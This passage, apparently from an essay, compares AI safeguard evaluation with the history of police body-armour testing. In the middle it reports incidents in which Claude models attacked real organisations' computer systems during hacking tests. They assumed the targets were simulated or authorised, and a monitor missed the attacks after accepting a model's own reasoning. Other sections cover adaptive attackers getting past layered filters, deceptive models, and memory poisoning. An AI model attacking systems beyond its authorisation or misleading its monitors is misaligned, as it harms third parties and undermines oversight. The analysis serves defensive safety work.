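| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |

For each pairing of a technique and a condition, Dung and Mai asked whether the condition would remove something the technique relies on. They judged that AI systems could not undermine human feedback by colluding, because it comes from many people. With AI feedback, the model that gives the ratings might collude with the model it rates, so they judged that collusion could undermine this technique.

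Dung and Mai used experimental evidence where it existed. Other researchers had produced emergent misalignment in models trained with human feedback, so human feedback evidently does not prevent it. Nobody outside the company that made those models knew whether it had also used AI feedback to train them. Dung and Mai assumed that AI feedback would fail in the same way because the two kinds of training are so similar.

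By these judgements, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback fails under five of them. All three fit easily into the way companies already train language models, which makes them cheap to adopt but also largely explains why they have the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, although they knew of no leading model that had been trained by debate.

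The individual judgements are less secure than this grouping. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table contradicts their discussion in three places. For example, they mark iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in the table, but warn in the discussion that it may be prone to both. If the discussion is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses rather than two.

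We also can't infer much from a shared condition about how often techniques will fail together, because Dung and Mai count a condition against a technique if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model learns to deceive its developers, and three techniques are all vulnerable to deception. If deception makes each one fail 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that deception defeats all three is 0.08 per cent. If each fails 95 per cent of the time instead, the chance is 8.6 per cent, about a hundred times as high, but the table would look the same.

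Developers may also be unwilling to accept the burden of using a technique. This is a different kind of failure from the rest, because a technique that nobody uses is like a vest left in the locker. The comparison covers only ways of training or designing a model, so it leaves out the classifiers, monitors and access limits that companies put around one. Dung and Mai expect those to be valuable additions because they work so differently.

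### One false premise and several safeguards

Incidents during safety tests show that even very different safeguards can depend on the same assumption. In September 2026 Anthropic published its assessment of four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests, which were hacking exercises against fictional targets. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

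The isolation was the outermost safeguard, and it failed completely. The model's own restraint should have been the next, because developers train models not to attack other people's systems. But according to its instructions, no such systems were within reach. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and continued the attack.

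The belief that the test was sealed off also made other precautions look unnecessary. The instructions did not list the systems the models were allowed to attack. The models ran without the classifiers that block hacking on Anthropic's public services, which is normal in such tests because the classifiers would block the exercise. Both choices would have been fairly safe in a sealed environment.

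The same premise also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic later used to review the record of the Mythos 5 case. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

The shared premise only partly explains what looks like a textbook common-cause failure. In July, Anthropic reported that the models had attacked real systems because they apparently believed the systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It became more willing to mention possible harm, but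 its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, wrongly assuming that the company was part of the exercise and that the attack was authorised. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The failed isolation exposed an existing weakness in the models' restraint, and the mistaken instructions made that weakness worse. Multiplying the chance of a configuration mistake by the chance that Claude attacks a real company in ordinary use would have greatly underestimated the risk, because whenever this isolation failed, the model had just been told to attack something.

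Safeguards that did not depend on the premise would have done better. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on its public services would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. The company has also introduced monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Such monitors can detect a connection without relying on the model's account of where it is running.

### Attackers who look for the overlap

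The arithmetic so far is for attacks that arrive at random, like shell fragments. But an adaptive attacker studies the defence and chooses an attack to get past it. For example, someone who knows that a police officer is wearing a vest and a plate can aim at the head.

Some critics object that studying correlated failures is pointless for AI because an intelligent opponent doesn't choose inputs at random. Two filters may fail on unrelated inputs in random testing, but if any input gets past both, the opponent can look for it and then use only that input. The filters then fail together, even though the tester found no correlation. In the AI programming experiment, random cases defeated the worst group of three programs 419 times in a million. An opponent who knew which cases defeated the group, and could choose them, could have succeeded every time.

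*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this objection. In tests on a set of dangerous requests, layered filters stopped every conventional attack but failed against most attacks designed with the layers in mind.

A low failure rate on random attacks does not make a system safe from a determined person, but the overlap between layers still matters, because the attacker has to find it and a smaller overlap takes longer to find. An attacker who tries one new idea after another will get past a single filter that misses 10 per cent of attacks after about ten attempts on average. Getting past three independent filters of the same quality will take about 1,000 attempts. If a tenth of each filter's failures have a cause common to all three, it will take about 93.

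Extra attempts take time and give a monitor more chances to detect the attacker. If it detects one attempt in a hundred, an attacker who needs ten attempts has about a 10 per cent chance of being detected. That chance rises to about 61 per cent for 93 attempts, and detection is practically certain for 1,000. A skilled attacker would need fewer attempts in each case and could spread them over many accounts, but filters with less in common would still take more work to get past.

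Layers of different kinds are likely to share fewer weaknesses than several copies of the same kind. A model, a classifier and a monitor that all read text can be misled by the same well-chosen words, as the model's reasoning misled the monitor in the Mythos 5 case. But a computer cannot use a password it does not have, however the request is worded. Ghanem makes a similar point about software, where a mathematical proof or a fixed rule can catch mistakes that all language models tend to miss, though only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to cover.

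McKenzie and colleagues still consider layering a sound principle, and their results support this, since an attacker using only conventional methods would have failed. That protection lasts only until somebody publishes an attack that works on every layer.

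## Finding the failure modes before deployment

Developers would rather find such an attack themselves, while they can still change the system. The people who developed police armour likewise looked for failure modes, the particular ways something can go wrong. For example, a vest may let a bullet through, or it may stop the bullet but still let the blow rupture the wearer's liver.

### The police armour programme

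From 1971 to 1976 the National Institute of Justice and its predecessor spent more than $3 million developing a police vest. Lester Shubin, who managed the agency's equipment programme, thought Kevlar might stop bullets. He and Nicholas Montanarelli, an Army technologist, fired at a folded piece of it on a shooting range, and it stopped the bullets.

Researchers then checked this properly, worked out how many plies a vest needed, and studied the injuries a wearer could suffer even when the armour stopped the bullet, before giving vests to police officers.

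The number of plies depended on the injuries as well as the bullets. In *Protective Garments for Public Officials*, Montanarelli, Hawkins and colleagues (1973) describe an attempt to hide armour in an ordinary jacket. They compared twelve materials, including nylon, rayon and graphite yarn, and chose a DuPont fibre, an early form of Kevlar. Five plies stopped a .38 bullet at 800 feet per second. Their trial jacket had five plies on the right side and ten on the left, and only the left looked bulky.

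Five plies were enough to prevent penetration, but the team also needed to learn about injuries. They shot 33 animals wearing various materials, then examined their organs and measured their blood oxygen. They judged that a man wearing ten plies would probably not need surgery after a hit in the chest, but might after one over the liver or spleen. They tested five plies on only three animals, which suffered some lung and tissue damage but no serious wounds. The team warned that they could not tell from so few animals how well the jacket would protect a man.

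They also had to decide how much injury to accept. They proposed that the wearer should be able to walk away from the shooting, and that any injury needing surgery should carry no more than a 10 per cent risk of death. The target for the later police trial was 95 per cent survival after a hit from a .38. It was also stricter about surgery, allowing at most a 10 per cent chance that the wearer would need an operation.

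Army researchers working on the seven-ply police vest found that Kevlar stopped bullets less well when wet, and that sunlight, bleach, dry-cleaning fluid and repeated washing weakened it. The designers added waterproofing and a cover that kept out the light.

After a small trial in three cities, police in fifteen cities tried 5,000 garments in 1975, including 800 from commercial suppliers. Each department served more than 250,000 people and had an above-average rate of assaults on officers. During the year, armour protected officers in 18 shootings. Manufacturers were selling vests in quantity before the trial began, and an officer's vest had already stopped a .38 bullet in Detroit in May 1973.

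### A longer list with each standard

The agency published its first armour standard in 1972 because police wanted a way to check manufacturers' competing claims. Each of the next two editions added ways a vest could fail.

| Standard | Published | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0101.00 | March 1972 | Penetration only, with three levels of protection |
| 0101.01 | December 1978 | Depth of the dent behind the armour; wet armour |
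| 0101.02 | March 1985 | Angled shots; repeated shots; a class for more powerful handguns |
| 0101.03 | April 1987 | Clearer rules for labels, measurements and passing |
| 0101.04 | September 2000 | New test bullets; a second dent measurement on each panel; a test of the speed at which the armour fails |

Researchers knew by 1973 that water weakened Kevlar, but the standard did not require wet tests until the end of 1978. Untreated vests lost more than 20 per cent of their stopping power when soaked. Sweat also weakened them, as government researchers found when they had officers exercise in the vests on a hot, humid day.

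The delay may be partly because noticing a weakness is easier than writing a test that every laboratory can repeat. By 2000 "wet" meant a measured spray of water for three minutes on each side. Angled shots took even longer to enter the standard, although bullets seldom hit at exactly a right angle and some fabrics are up to 20 per cent less effective when they hit at other angles.

The 2000 standard made the test less realistic in one way, by bringing back an older practice of smoothing the vest flat after each shot. This probably made results more consistent between laboratories, but officers in a gunfight don't smooth their vests between shots.

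### What a pass proves

Under the 2000 standard, a laboratory fired 48 shots at each model of soft vest, 24 with each of two kinds of bullet, and one penetration was enough to fail it. Suppose that every shot has the same chance p of going through and that the shots are independent. The chance that the vest stops all n of them is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

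Statisticians call this value the 95 per cent upper bound. If the real penetration rate were any higher, the vest would have less than one chance in twenty of passing.

| Test under the 2000 standard | Shots, none going through | Upper bound on penetrations per shot |
|---|---|---|
| Soft vest, one kind of bullet | 24 | 12% |
| Soft vest, both kinds together | 48 | 6% |
| Rifle plate, Type III | 12 | 22% |
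| Armour-piercing rifle plate, Type IV | 2 | 78% |

Most certified armour is probably much better than this, but the test alone cannot prove it. The 6 per cent figure also assumes that both kinds of bullet are equally likely to get through.

The same formula shows how little the early trials could establish. With three animals tested and no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is 63 per cent. For the 18 police shootings, the bound is 15 per cent if no vest failed during the trial and higher if any did, and the National Institute of Justice gives only the number of successes. Supporting the target of 95 per cent survival would have taken 59 shootings without a death.

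In practice the shots are not independent, because six of them hit the same panel and one unusually good roll of fabric could let every sample pass. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show how much this can matter by analysing 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. When they treated the events as independent, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slightly. When they allowed for clustering, they could not distinguish the improvement from chance. Tests of AI safeguards have the same weakness, since a hundred rewordings of one jailbreak are not independent attacks.

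A pass is even less convincing when a manufacturer can make repeated attempts. A vest that lets through one bullet in twenty has about a 9 per cent chance of stopping all 48 test shots. If its manufacturer submitted five slightly different versions, there would be a 36 per cent chance that at least one passed. Between 1987 and 2001 the American testing centre tested more than 2,600 models and more than 1,600 met the standard, but those totals do not show how many were second attempts. AI developers can test every draft of a model and publish only the last result, so they should also publish how many drafts they tested.

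Field use eventually provides better evidence. In 2001 the National Institute of Justice knew of no bullet within a vest's rating that had gone through it, and it credited body armour with about 1,000 saves from gunfire. A thousand stops with no failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.3 per cent. That figure is too optimistic, because many of the bullets were probably weaker than the vest's rating and a failure may have gone unnoticed. A new material has no such record when it goes on sale.

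### Firing until the armour fails

A vest that barely passes gets the same certificate as one that passes by a wide margin. Manufacturers can tell them apart by firing faster bullets until they find V50, the speed at which half the bullets penetrate.

Suppose a vest has a rated speed of 1,430 feet per second and a V50 of 1,700, and that its penetration curve is normal with a standard deviation of 60. The rated speed is then 4.5 standard deviations below V50, so about three in a million bullets at that speed would go through. The usual V50 calculation needs only ten bullets, five that the armour stopped and five that went through. Those ten shots would support a much stronger claim than 48 passes, provided the curve remains normal that far below V50. Testers do not fire the million bullets needed to check this, and a badly sewn seam would not follow the curve.

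V50 tests also don't measure injury behind the armour, and in 2001 manufacturers had no common method for running them. The American standard therefore kept its pass-or-fail test and added a second test, without a pass mark, to measure the speed at which the armour fails. This was partly to provide a baseline for checking used vests.

AI companies hire red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company can stop a team after a hundred hours of failed attacks, or give it more time and access until it succeeds. Continuing costs more, but the company then learns what breaks and how much effort the attack took.

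### Dragon Skin

In May 2006 the US Army tested Dragon Skin, a flexible vest of overlapping ceramic discs made by Pinnacle Armor. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Brig. Gen. Brown from the Pentagon* (2007) describes the plan, in which a private laboratory would shoot 27 vests with armour-piercing rifle bullets and a single penetration would fail the design. Some vests would be shot at room temperature and others after heat, cold or a two-hour soak in motor oil.

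The vest failed at room temperature, when the second shot at the front went through a place that only one disc covered. The Army could have stopped there, but it continued, by its own account out of fairness to the manufacturer, and found a separate weakness. Technicians had cycled one vest between about −32°C and 49°C, roughly what armour goes through in the hold of an aircraft flying between hot airfields. The glue gave way and discs slid to the bottom of the vest. Both shots at the back then went through because no ceramic was left there to stop them.

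By the time the Army ended the test, 13 of 48 shots had gone through and four of eight vests had failed. One penetration was enough to reject the vest, but a single penetration would not have revealed the problem with the glue. Pinnacle might then have thickened the discs and returned with a vest that still came apart in the heat.

Pinnacle disputed the result. In a statement that David Crane published at Defense Review, the company objected that the Army had tested fewer than a third of the 30 vests it bought, and so had never completed the test. Murray Neal, Pinnacle's chief executive, argued in testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Body Armor Programs* (2008) that Dragon Skin had failed only at the laboratory where the Army's own Interceptor armour always passed. He asked for an independent test.

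The first objection is weak, because more shots could not have undone 13 penetrations. Neal had a better reason to want an independent test, since the Army's test director worked for the office that supplied Interceptor. But the Army says that Neal watched every shot, and that Dragon Skin had also failed an Air Force test that February.

NBC News paid for a rival test in Germany in May 2007. Peel (2015), an official of the same Army office, reports in *Dragon Skin* that Dragon Skin stopped all 15 bullets, while Interceptor let through the fourth bullet in one series and the sixth in another. Dragon Skin may have been better against repeated hits.

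But 15 stops leave an upper bound of 18 per cent on the chance of penetration per shot, so NBC's result does not rule out an occasional penetration like the one the Army saw at room temperature. NBC's laboratory also did not heat or chill the vests, so more shots would not have exposed the weak glue. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing who had vouched for NBC's test, at first defended Dragon Skin before Congress. According to *Dragon Skin Takes a Beating on Hill* (2007), he backed away when lawmakers confronted him with the Army's data.

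### Listing failures on paper

Engineers can look for a flaw like weak glue before anyone shoots at the armour. In failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the method to training by human ratings, which might teach a model to deceive the people who rate it. Pan and colleagues add many other failures, including false entries in an agent's memory and test systems with an unintended route to the internet.

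| Part | How it could fail | Possible effect | How testers might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue in a Dragon Skin vest | Loosens in heat or cold | Discs slide down and leave the back exposed | X-ray after a temperature cycle |
| Training by human ratings | Rewards answers that deceive the raters | The model takes harmful actions nobody asked for | With great difficulty, since its answers look good |
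| An agent's memory | An attacker plants a false entry | The agent acts on it days later | The same unsupported claim keeps returning |
| A sealed test system | Someone leaves an internet connection open | The agent attacks a real company | Traffic leaves the test system |

Engineers often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This method can rank a rare catastrophe below a minor fault. A deceptive model might score 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 10 for difficulty of detection, which gives 200. A minor fault that is common and fairly hard to spot might score 3, 9 and 8, which gives 216. Developers should therefore rank the most severe failures separately.

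Checking each part separately can also miss failures that arise from several parts together. Pan and colleagues imagine an assistant for maintenance workers that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician follows it. Each step looks reasonable in isolation, but the technician makes the wrong repair.

Once testers have a list of failure modes, they can try to provoke the failures instead of waiting for them. They can give an agent far more tasks than usual, feed it corrupted or hostile material, or break a tool it depends on. Breaking a tool is the most like heating a vest, because it changes the surroundings but not the attack. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success if the agent stopped and asked for help, and as a failure if it reached the right answer by unsound reasoning.

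### Arguing that a system is safe enough

After testing, somebody still has to decide whether to release the system. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British Ministry of Defence standard. The developer can argue that a weak model lacks the ability to do serious harm, but the argument for a more capable model has to rest on the safeguards.

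*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety argument for an imaginary company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no experience of the subject and less than $30,000 to spend. The main claim is that, with safeguards in place, the expected harm from the model stays below a set threshold. That claim depends on smaller ones that a critic can check. For example, the test requests must resemble what real attackers would ask, the red team must be more skilled than the novices, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the released product.

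The company records how many harmful requests each member of the red team gets answered and how many hours it takes. When it would have closed a member's account, it tells them but leaves the account open to avoid wasting their time. It then adds to their hours the time a novice would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

The company then estimates how many attackers would give up. Suppose that causing the harm takes a novice 2,000 hours without AI, and that one would-be attacker in 1,000 would persist that long. With an unprotected model, the task takes 500 hours and 20 in 1,000 persist. If the safeguards add 700 hours of searching for jailbreaks, the total is 1,200 hours and perhaps four in 1,000 persist. The protected model adds three successful attackers per 1,000, compared with 19 for the unprotected one.

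If someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone, the 700 hours disappear and the number of extra attackers returns to 19 until the company fixes it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company keep testing after release, buy jailbreaks on the black market, and act before its forecast for the coming month crosses the threshold.

The least certain number in this calculation is how long people would persist, which the company has to estimate largely from expert judgement. A reviewer who disagrees with the estimate can at least change it and see whether the conclusion still holds. That reviewer should come from outside the company, because the company writing the argument usually wants to release the model, much as Pinnacle wanted to sell its vest.

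### What developers have to disclose

The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five voluntary steps for developers. Developers should state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are meant to stop, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. It also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or check it.

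The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary too, but it helps companies show that they comply with a binding law. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework for managing severe risks from their most capable models, report to the EU's AI Office on each of these models, and report serious incidents. The research organisation METR has drafted a similar sample framework, with sections on monitoring after release and protecting staff who raise concerns.

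Most large developers already had their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that new laws increasingly make these frameworks part of reporting requirements, so it matters more that the frameworks commit companies to something a regulator can check.

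Some companies disclose a good deal about the limits of their safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 included what its monitor missed and the jailbreaks that government testers found. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which is critical of the industry, credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence for their safeguards against biological misuse.

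Readers of such reports should look for the number of tests behind each percentage. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 97.3 per cent on biology jailbreaks could come from one failure in 37 prompts or 27 in 1,000. The upper bound on the failure rate would be about 12 per cent with 37 prompts and under 4 per cent with 1,000.

### What a useful rating would state

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies. It recommends assessing each major way a company offers a model separately, since a vetted laboratory may get weaker safeguards than the public does. It also recommends that companies publish how often their models refuse harmless requests and how well the models perform once someone bypasses the safeguards.

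Most of this could fit on a short label. The vest below is a real class from the 2000 standard, and the AI safeguard is invented.

| | Type II police vest | Biology safeguard on a public chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 mm bullets at about 1,205 ft/s and .357 Magnum at about 1,430 ft/s | Biology graduates with no inside information, 100 hours each |
| Conditions | Wet, on clay, two shots in six at an angle | Current model, all classifiers on, no retraining |
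| Sample | 48 shots at four vests | 59 people working separately |
| Result | No penetrations | Nobody obtained usable instructions |
| Upper bound | 6% per shot | 5% per attacker |
| Known failures | Rifle bullets; some blades | Anyone who can retrain the model |
| Test again | After any change to the plies | After a new model or tool, or in six months |

The AI test in the table would take 5,900 hours, or about three years of work for one person. A large developer could do that for a major release, and could use automated attackers after small repairs if it stated this on the label. It should also withdraw the label when the system changes, because Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply.

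### Building to the test

One objection to ratings is that manufacturers will design for the test. Extra Kevlar makes a vest heavier and harder to sell, so they have good reason to stop adding it as soon as the vest passes. AI developers have a similar reason to stop tightening their classifiers once they pass, since stricter ones turn away more customers. They could also train a model on the published attacks until it refused all of them, while leaving it open to slightly different ones.

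To some extent, designing for the test is what buyers want. A vest built to pass a .357 Magnum test will protect an officer from a .357 Magnum. It becomes a problem when the test is easier than real use, as it was before 1978, when a vest could pass dry and then fail when wet with an officer's sweat. Still, police in 1972 had no standard at all and had to rely on the manufacturers' word.

AI testers can make this kind of gaming harder than armour testers can. Every armour laboratory has to fire the same bullets, so manufacturers know which bullets their armour will face. AI testers can publish their method but keep some of the attacks secret, replacing them after each use. They can also let skilled people choose their own attacks and report how long those people took to succeed. With no pass mark, a developer can improve the result only by making the system harder to break.

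Attackers would read the ratings too, and might use a list of known failures to decide where to start. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers share their full justification with trusted outsiders and publish a version with the sensitive parts removed. Developers can tell the public that a safeguard fails against anyone able to retrain the model, and still withhold the exact words that get past its chat classifier.

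## Safeguards that pass the test and weaken in use

A label like the one for the police vest is based on shooting new armour in a laboratory. Until 2005 the American standard did not account for what happened to a vest afterwards, although officers sweat into their vests, bend them every time they get into a car and leave them in hot vehicles.

In 2001 NIJ called Zylon promising and knew of no vest that had failed to stop a bullet it was rated to stop, but in 2003 a bullet went through a Zylon vest.

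### The Forest Hills shooting

In the summer of 2003 a gunman shot a police officer in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania. The bullet pierced the front of the officer's vest and seriously injured him. The vest was an Ultima, which Second Chance Body Armor made entirely from layers of Zylon. It met the NIJ standard and was at most about eight months old.

The gunman had used a .40-calibre pistol, and the bullet was no faster than those in the National Institute of Justice's (NIJ) tests. According to NIJ's *Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2004), this was the first case reported to the agency in which compliant armour appeared to fail against a bullet it was designed to stop. The agency soon learned of two more apparent penetrations of Zylon vests, and in one of them the officer died.

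Investigators could not cut up the front panel because prosecutors needed it as evidence. They took yarns from the back panel and found them up to 30 per cent weaker than yarns from a new vest of the same model. But the bullet had also struck at a sharper slant than the 30 degrees that laboratories used for angled shots. The vest may have weakened, or the shot may have been of a kind the test never covered, or both.

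NIJ tried to reproduce the failure. Researchers kept 16 new panels in warm, humid air for five months, until the yarns were about as weak as those in the officer's back panel. They then shot these panels and 16 fresh ones six times each, varying the bullet, the twist of the barrel, the angle and the point of impact. None of the 192 bullets went through.

Only 96 of those shots hit weakened panels, so the chance of penetration per shot could still have been as high as about 3 per cent. Weak yarn alone was evidently not enough to make penetration likely. The National Institute of Justice's *Supplement I* (2004) suggests the experiment may have missed other factors. The officer's front panel may have been weaker than the back, folding and rubbing may have damaged small areas of it, and it may have been damp, whereas the researchers had shot dry panels. By August 2005 NIJ still had not established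 the cause.

### Four good vests out of 103

The National Institute of Justice also collected used Zylon vests from police departments and fired six bullets at one panel from each. Its *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005) gives the results.

| | Vests chosen as worst cases, shot dry | Wider sample, shot wet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vests tested | 28 | 75 | 103 |
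| At least one bullet went through | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| No bullet went through, but a dent was too deep | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Met the standard for new armour | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Bullets went through 58 per cent of the Zylon vests NIJ tested, and 91 per cent of the rest allowed a dent deeper than the permitted 44 mm in the clay behind them. We can't apply these percentages to the 240,000 or more Zylon vests then in use, because NIJ had picked the first 28 as likely to do badly. It wanted nearly 500 for the wider sample but got fewer than 80, partly because manufacturers were already buying vests back and departments did not have the models listed in NIJ's records. Even so, a material that fails this often in any sizeable sample is not fit for a vest.

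Neither age nor appearance showed which vests would fail. Bullets went through 66 per cent of vests less than five years old and 67 per cent of those a little over five years old. Inspectors graded each vest in the wider sample by eye before the shooting. Six of the ten with only light to moderate wear failed, as did 23 of the 31 in the worst condition. The proportion of Zylon was a somewhat better guide, since none of the four vests with less than 15 per cent Zylon plies let a bullet through.

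### How moisture breaks the fibre

A Zylon molecule is a long chain that contains many five-atom rings, called oxazole rings. Water can open these rings, a reaction called hydrolysis. The opened section resembles Kevlar and is weaker than the original, though the chain still holds together. A further reaction may then cut the chain. Light also appears to break the rings.

The damage hardly changes the yarn's stiffness, but the yarn snaps sooner. Fabric stops a bullet by absorbing its energy, and yarns from the Forest Hills vest absorbed only about half as much energy before breaking as yarns from a new vest. In 22 of the worst-case vests, the yarns had lost an average of 41 per cent of their strength.

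To separate the effects of heat and moisture, researchers sealed fresh Zylon yarn in argon-filled glass tubes and kept it at 55°C for seven months. It lost no significant strength. Yarns that had been weakening for months in a humid chamber stopped losing strength once the researchers dried the air. Zylon therefore seems to need outside moisture to break down in the heat.

Vest covers did little to keep that moisture out. Most were meant to stop liquid water, but vapour could still get through. The breathable covers that some makers chose for comfort made officers more likely to wear their vests, but also let humid air reach the fibre.

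An officer could not see this damage, because fabric with broken rings looks much like fabric with whole ones. Researchers detected it with infrared light, which different chemical bonds absorb at different wavelengths, but the readings from old and new yarn looked the same until the researchers subtracted one from the other.

A vest could apparently weaken without being worn. Yarns from a 2001 Ultima-type vest kept in the archive of NIJ's testing centre were 24 per cent weaker than those from an unworn 2003 vest. Some of that difference may date from manufacture, but yarns with more chemical damage had also lost more strength.

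A NASA researcher had already reported in 1995 that the fibre lost strength after soaking in water, and Zylon's Japanese manufacturer, Toyobo, stated in a 2001 bulletin that heat, humidity and light weakened it. The Justice Department later alleged that Toyobo had known since at least 2001 that Zylon degraded quickly in normal heat and humidity, and had published misleading data that understated the problem. Toyobo paid $66 million to settle the claims, so no court ruled on them. The published warnings could not have affected a vest's certification, because the standard applied only to new armour.

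### An extra panel for a weak vest

The vest maker Second Chance offered owners of some Zylon vests an upgrade kit, an extra panel to slip in with the old one. To find weakened vests, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) shot one panel from each used vest. If a bullet went through, researchers added a kit to the vest's other panel and shot that.

| Rating | Used vests screened | Vests that let a bullet through | Tested with a kit | Let a bullet through with a kit |
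|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level IIA | 26 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Level II | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Level IIIA | 18 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The kits improved the vests but did not make them as good as new. At every level, some dents in the clay were too deep, so a bullet that the vest stopped could still have seriously injured an officer.

The table probably makes the kits look slightly better than they were. Nobody tested the second panels without a kit, and some might have stopped all six bullets on their own, since one panel of a vest can be weaker than the other.

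Second Chance had tested the kits mainly by measuring V50, the speed at which half the bullets get through. National Institute of Justice researchers accepted its data but thought the company should also have taken vests already known to be weak and fired bullets at them that the vests were rated to stop. V50 tests on a mixture of used vests can give a reassuring average even if the worst vests would fail.

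### A signature in 2005 and a tumbling drum in 2008

In August 2005 NIJ introduced interim rules that dealt with ageing for the first time. A manufacturer had to show that a vest would keep its rated protection throughout its warranty. The manufacturer could either send NIJ the evidence or have a senior member of the company sign a certificate listing the vest's materials and promising to produce the evidence on demand. Manufacturers could not use the certificate for vests containing any material on NIJ's warning list, which began with Zylon. According to the Justice Department, all American armour makers stopped using Zylon at that point.

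The rules shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers, but for other materials NIJ still relied largely on the manufacturers' own assurances, though it planned to spot-check the certificates. There was no accepted way to test how a vest would perform after years of use, and waiting five years to certify a new one was impractical.

Forster, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Development of Soft Armor Conditioning Protocols for NIJ Standard–0101.06*, describe how government scientists designed a faster test. They wanted one that would have caught Zylon before it reached the police. They assumed that an officer wears a vest for 2,000 hours a year for five years, at about 35°C. A rule of thumb in chemistry is that a reaction runs twice as fast for every 10°C of extra heat, so at 65°C it would run eight times as fast:

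10,000 hours ÷ 2³ = 1,250 hours

The test temperature was realistic, since sensors in parked cars had recorded as much as 67°C. In the first trial, which lasted nine weeks, Zylon lost about 38 per cent of its strength and Kevlar-type fibre lost almost none. Nine weeks was too long for routine certification, so the team shortened the test to ten days by making the air hotter and damper and tumbling the vests continuously. In a confirming trial, Zylon lost about 32 per cent of its strength and the Kevlar-type fibre about 15 per cent.

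The final version, in the National Institute of Justice's *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2008), is slightly milder, to prevent condensation. Soft vests tumble for ten days at 65°C and 80 per cent humidity in a drum that turns 72,000 times, and then the laboratory shoots them. Rigid plates get the same heat and humidity without the tumbling, then a day of cycling between −15°C and 90°C and two drops onto concrete. Temperature cycling like this might well have exposed the weak glue in Dragon Skin.

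By the chemists' rule, ten days at 65°C amounts to about 1,900 hours of wear, or one year instead of five. The rule leaves out the added damage from tumbling, so one year is only a rough figure. Forster and colleagues call the procedure a "challenge test" and say it does not predict how long a vest will last. They aimed to match the damage in the Forest Hills vest, not a number of years. A fibre that broke down slowly by some other reaction could still pass.

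The 2008 standard also doesn't require a vest to stop a bullet when it is both worn from use and wet, a combination officers encounter every summer. Laboratories soak new vests before shooting them, but they shoot the vests tumbled to simulate wear while dry.

### Whether to go on wearing a weak vest

Throughout the investigation, NIJ told officers to keep wearing their Zylon vests until they could replace them, because weakened armour was better than none. Its own figures support this advice, even though it had just found only four good vests in 103.

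In the wet tests, ten of the 75 panels let through all six bullets, 24 let through between two and five, and 14 let through one. In total, between 27 and 43 per cent of the 450 bullets went through. The vests still stopped more than half the bullets, and an officer's attacker may well use a weaker bullet than those tested.

RAND estimates that a good vest cuts the risk of dying from a shot to the torso by about 71 per cent. A weakened vest that gives 57 per cent of that benefit would cut the risk by about 40 per cent. An officer in the weakened vest would lose the whole advantage if shot in the torso about 1.7 times as often, compared with 3.4 times as often in a good vest. An officer who does not know the vest is weak could therefore cancel its benefit with a much smaller increase in risk-taking.

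The advice therefore holds only when the alternative is no armour. It does not apply to someone who has a sound Kevlar vest available, and it does not justify a department in putting off buying replacements.

For an AI developer, the same reasoning justifies leaving a weakened classifier on while engineers repair it, but it does not justify keeping the model on sale. A police officer will face guns with or without a vest, whereas the developer decides whether people can use the model. If the developer released the model only because it trusted the classifier, it has to reconsider the release when the classifier turns out to be weak.

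### How AI safeguards weaken

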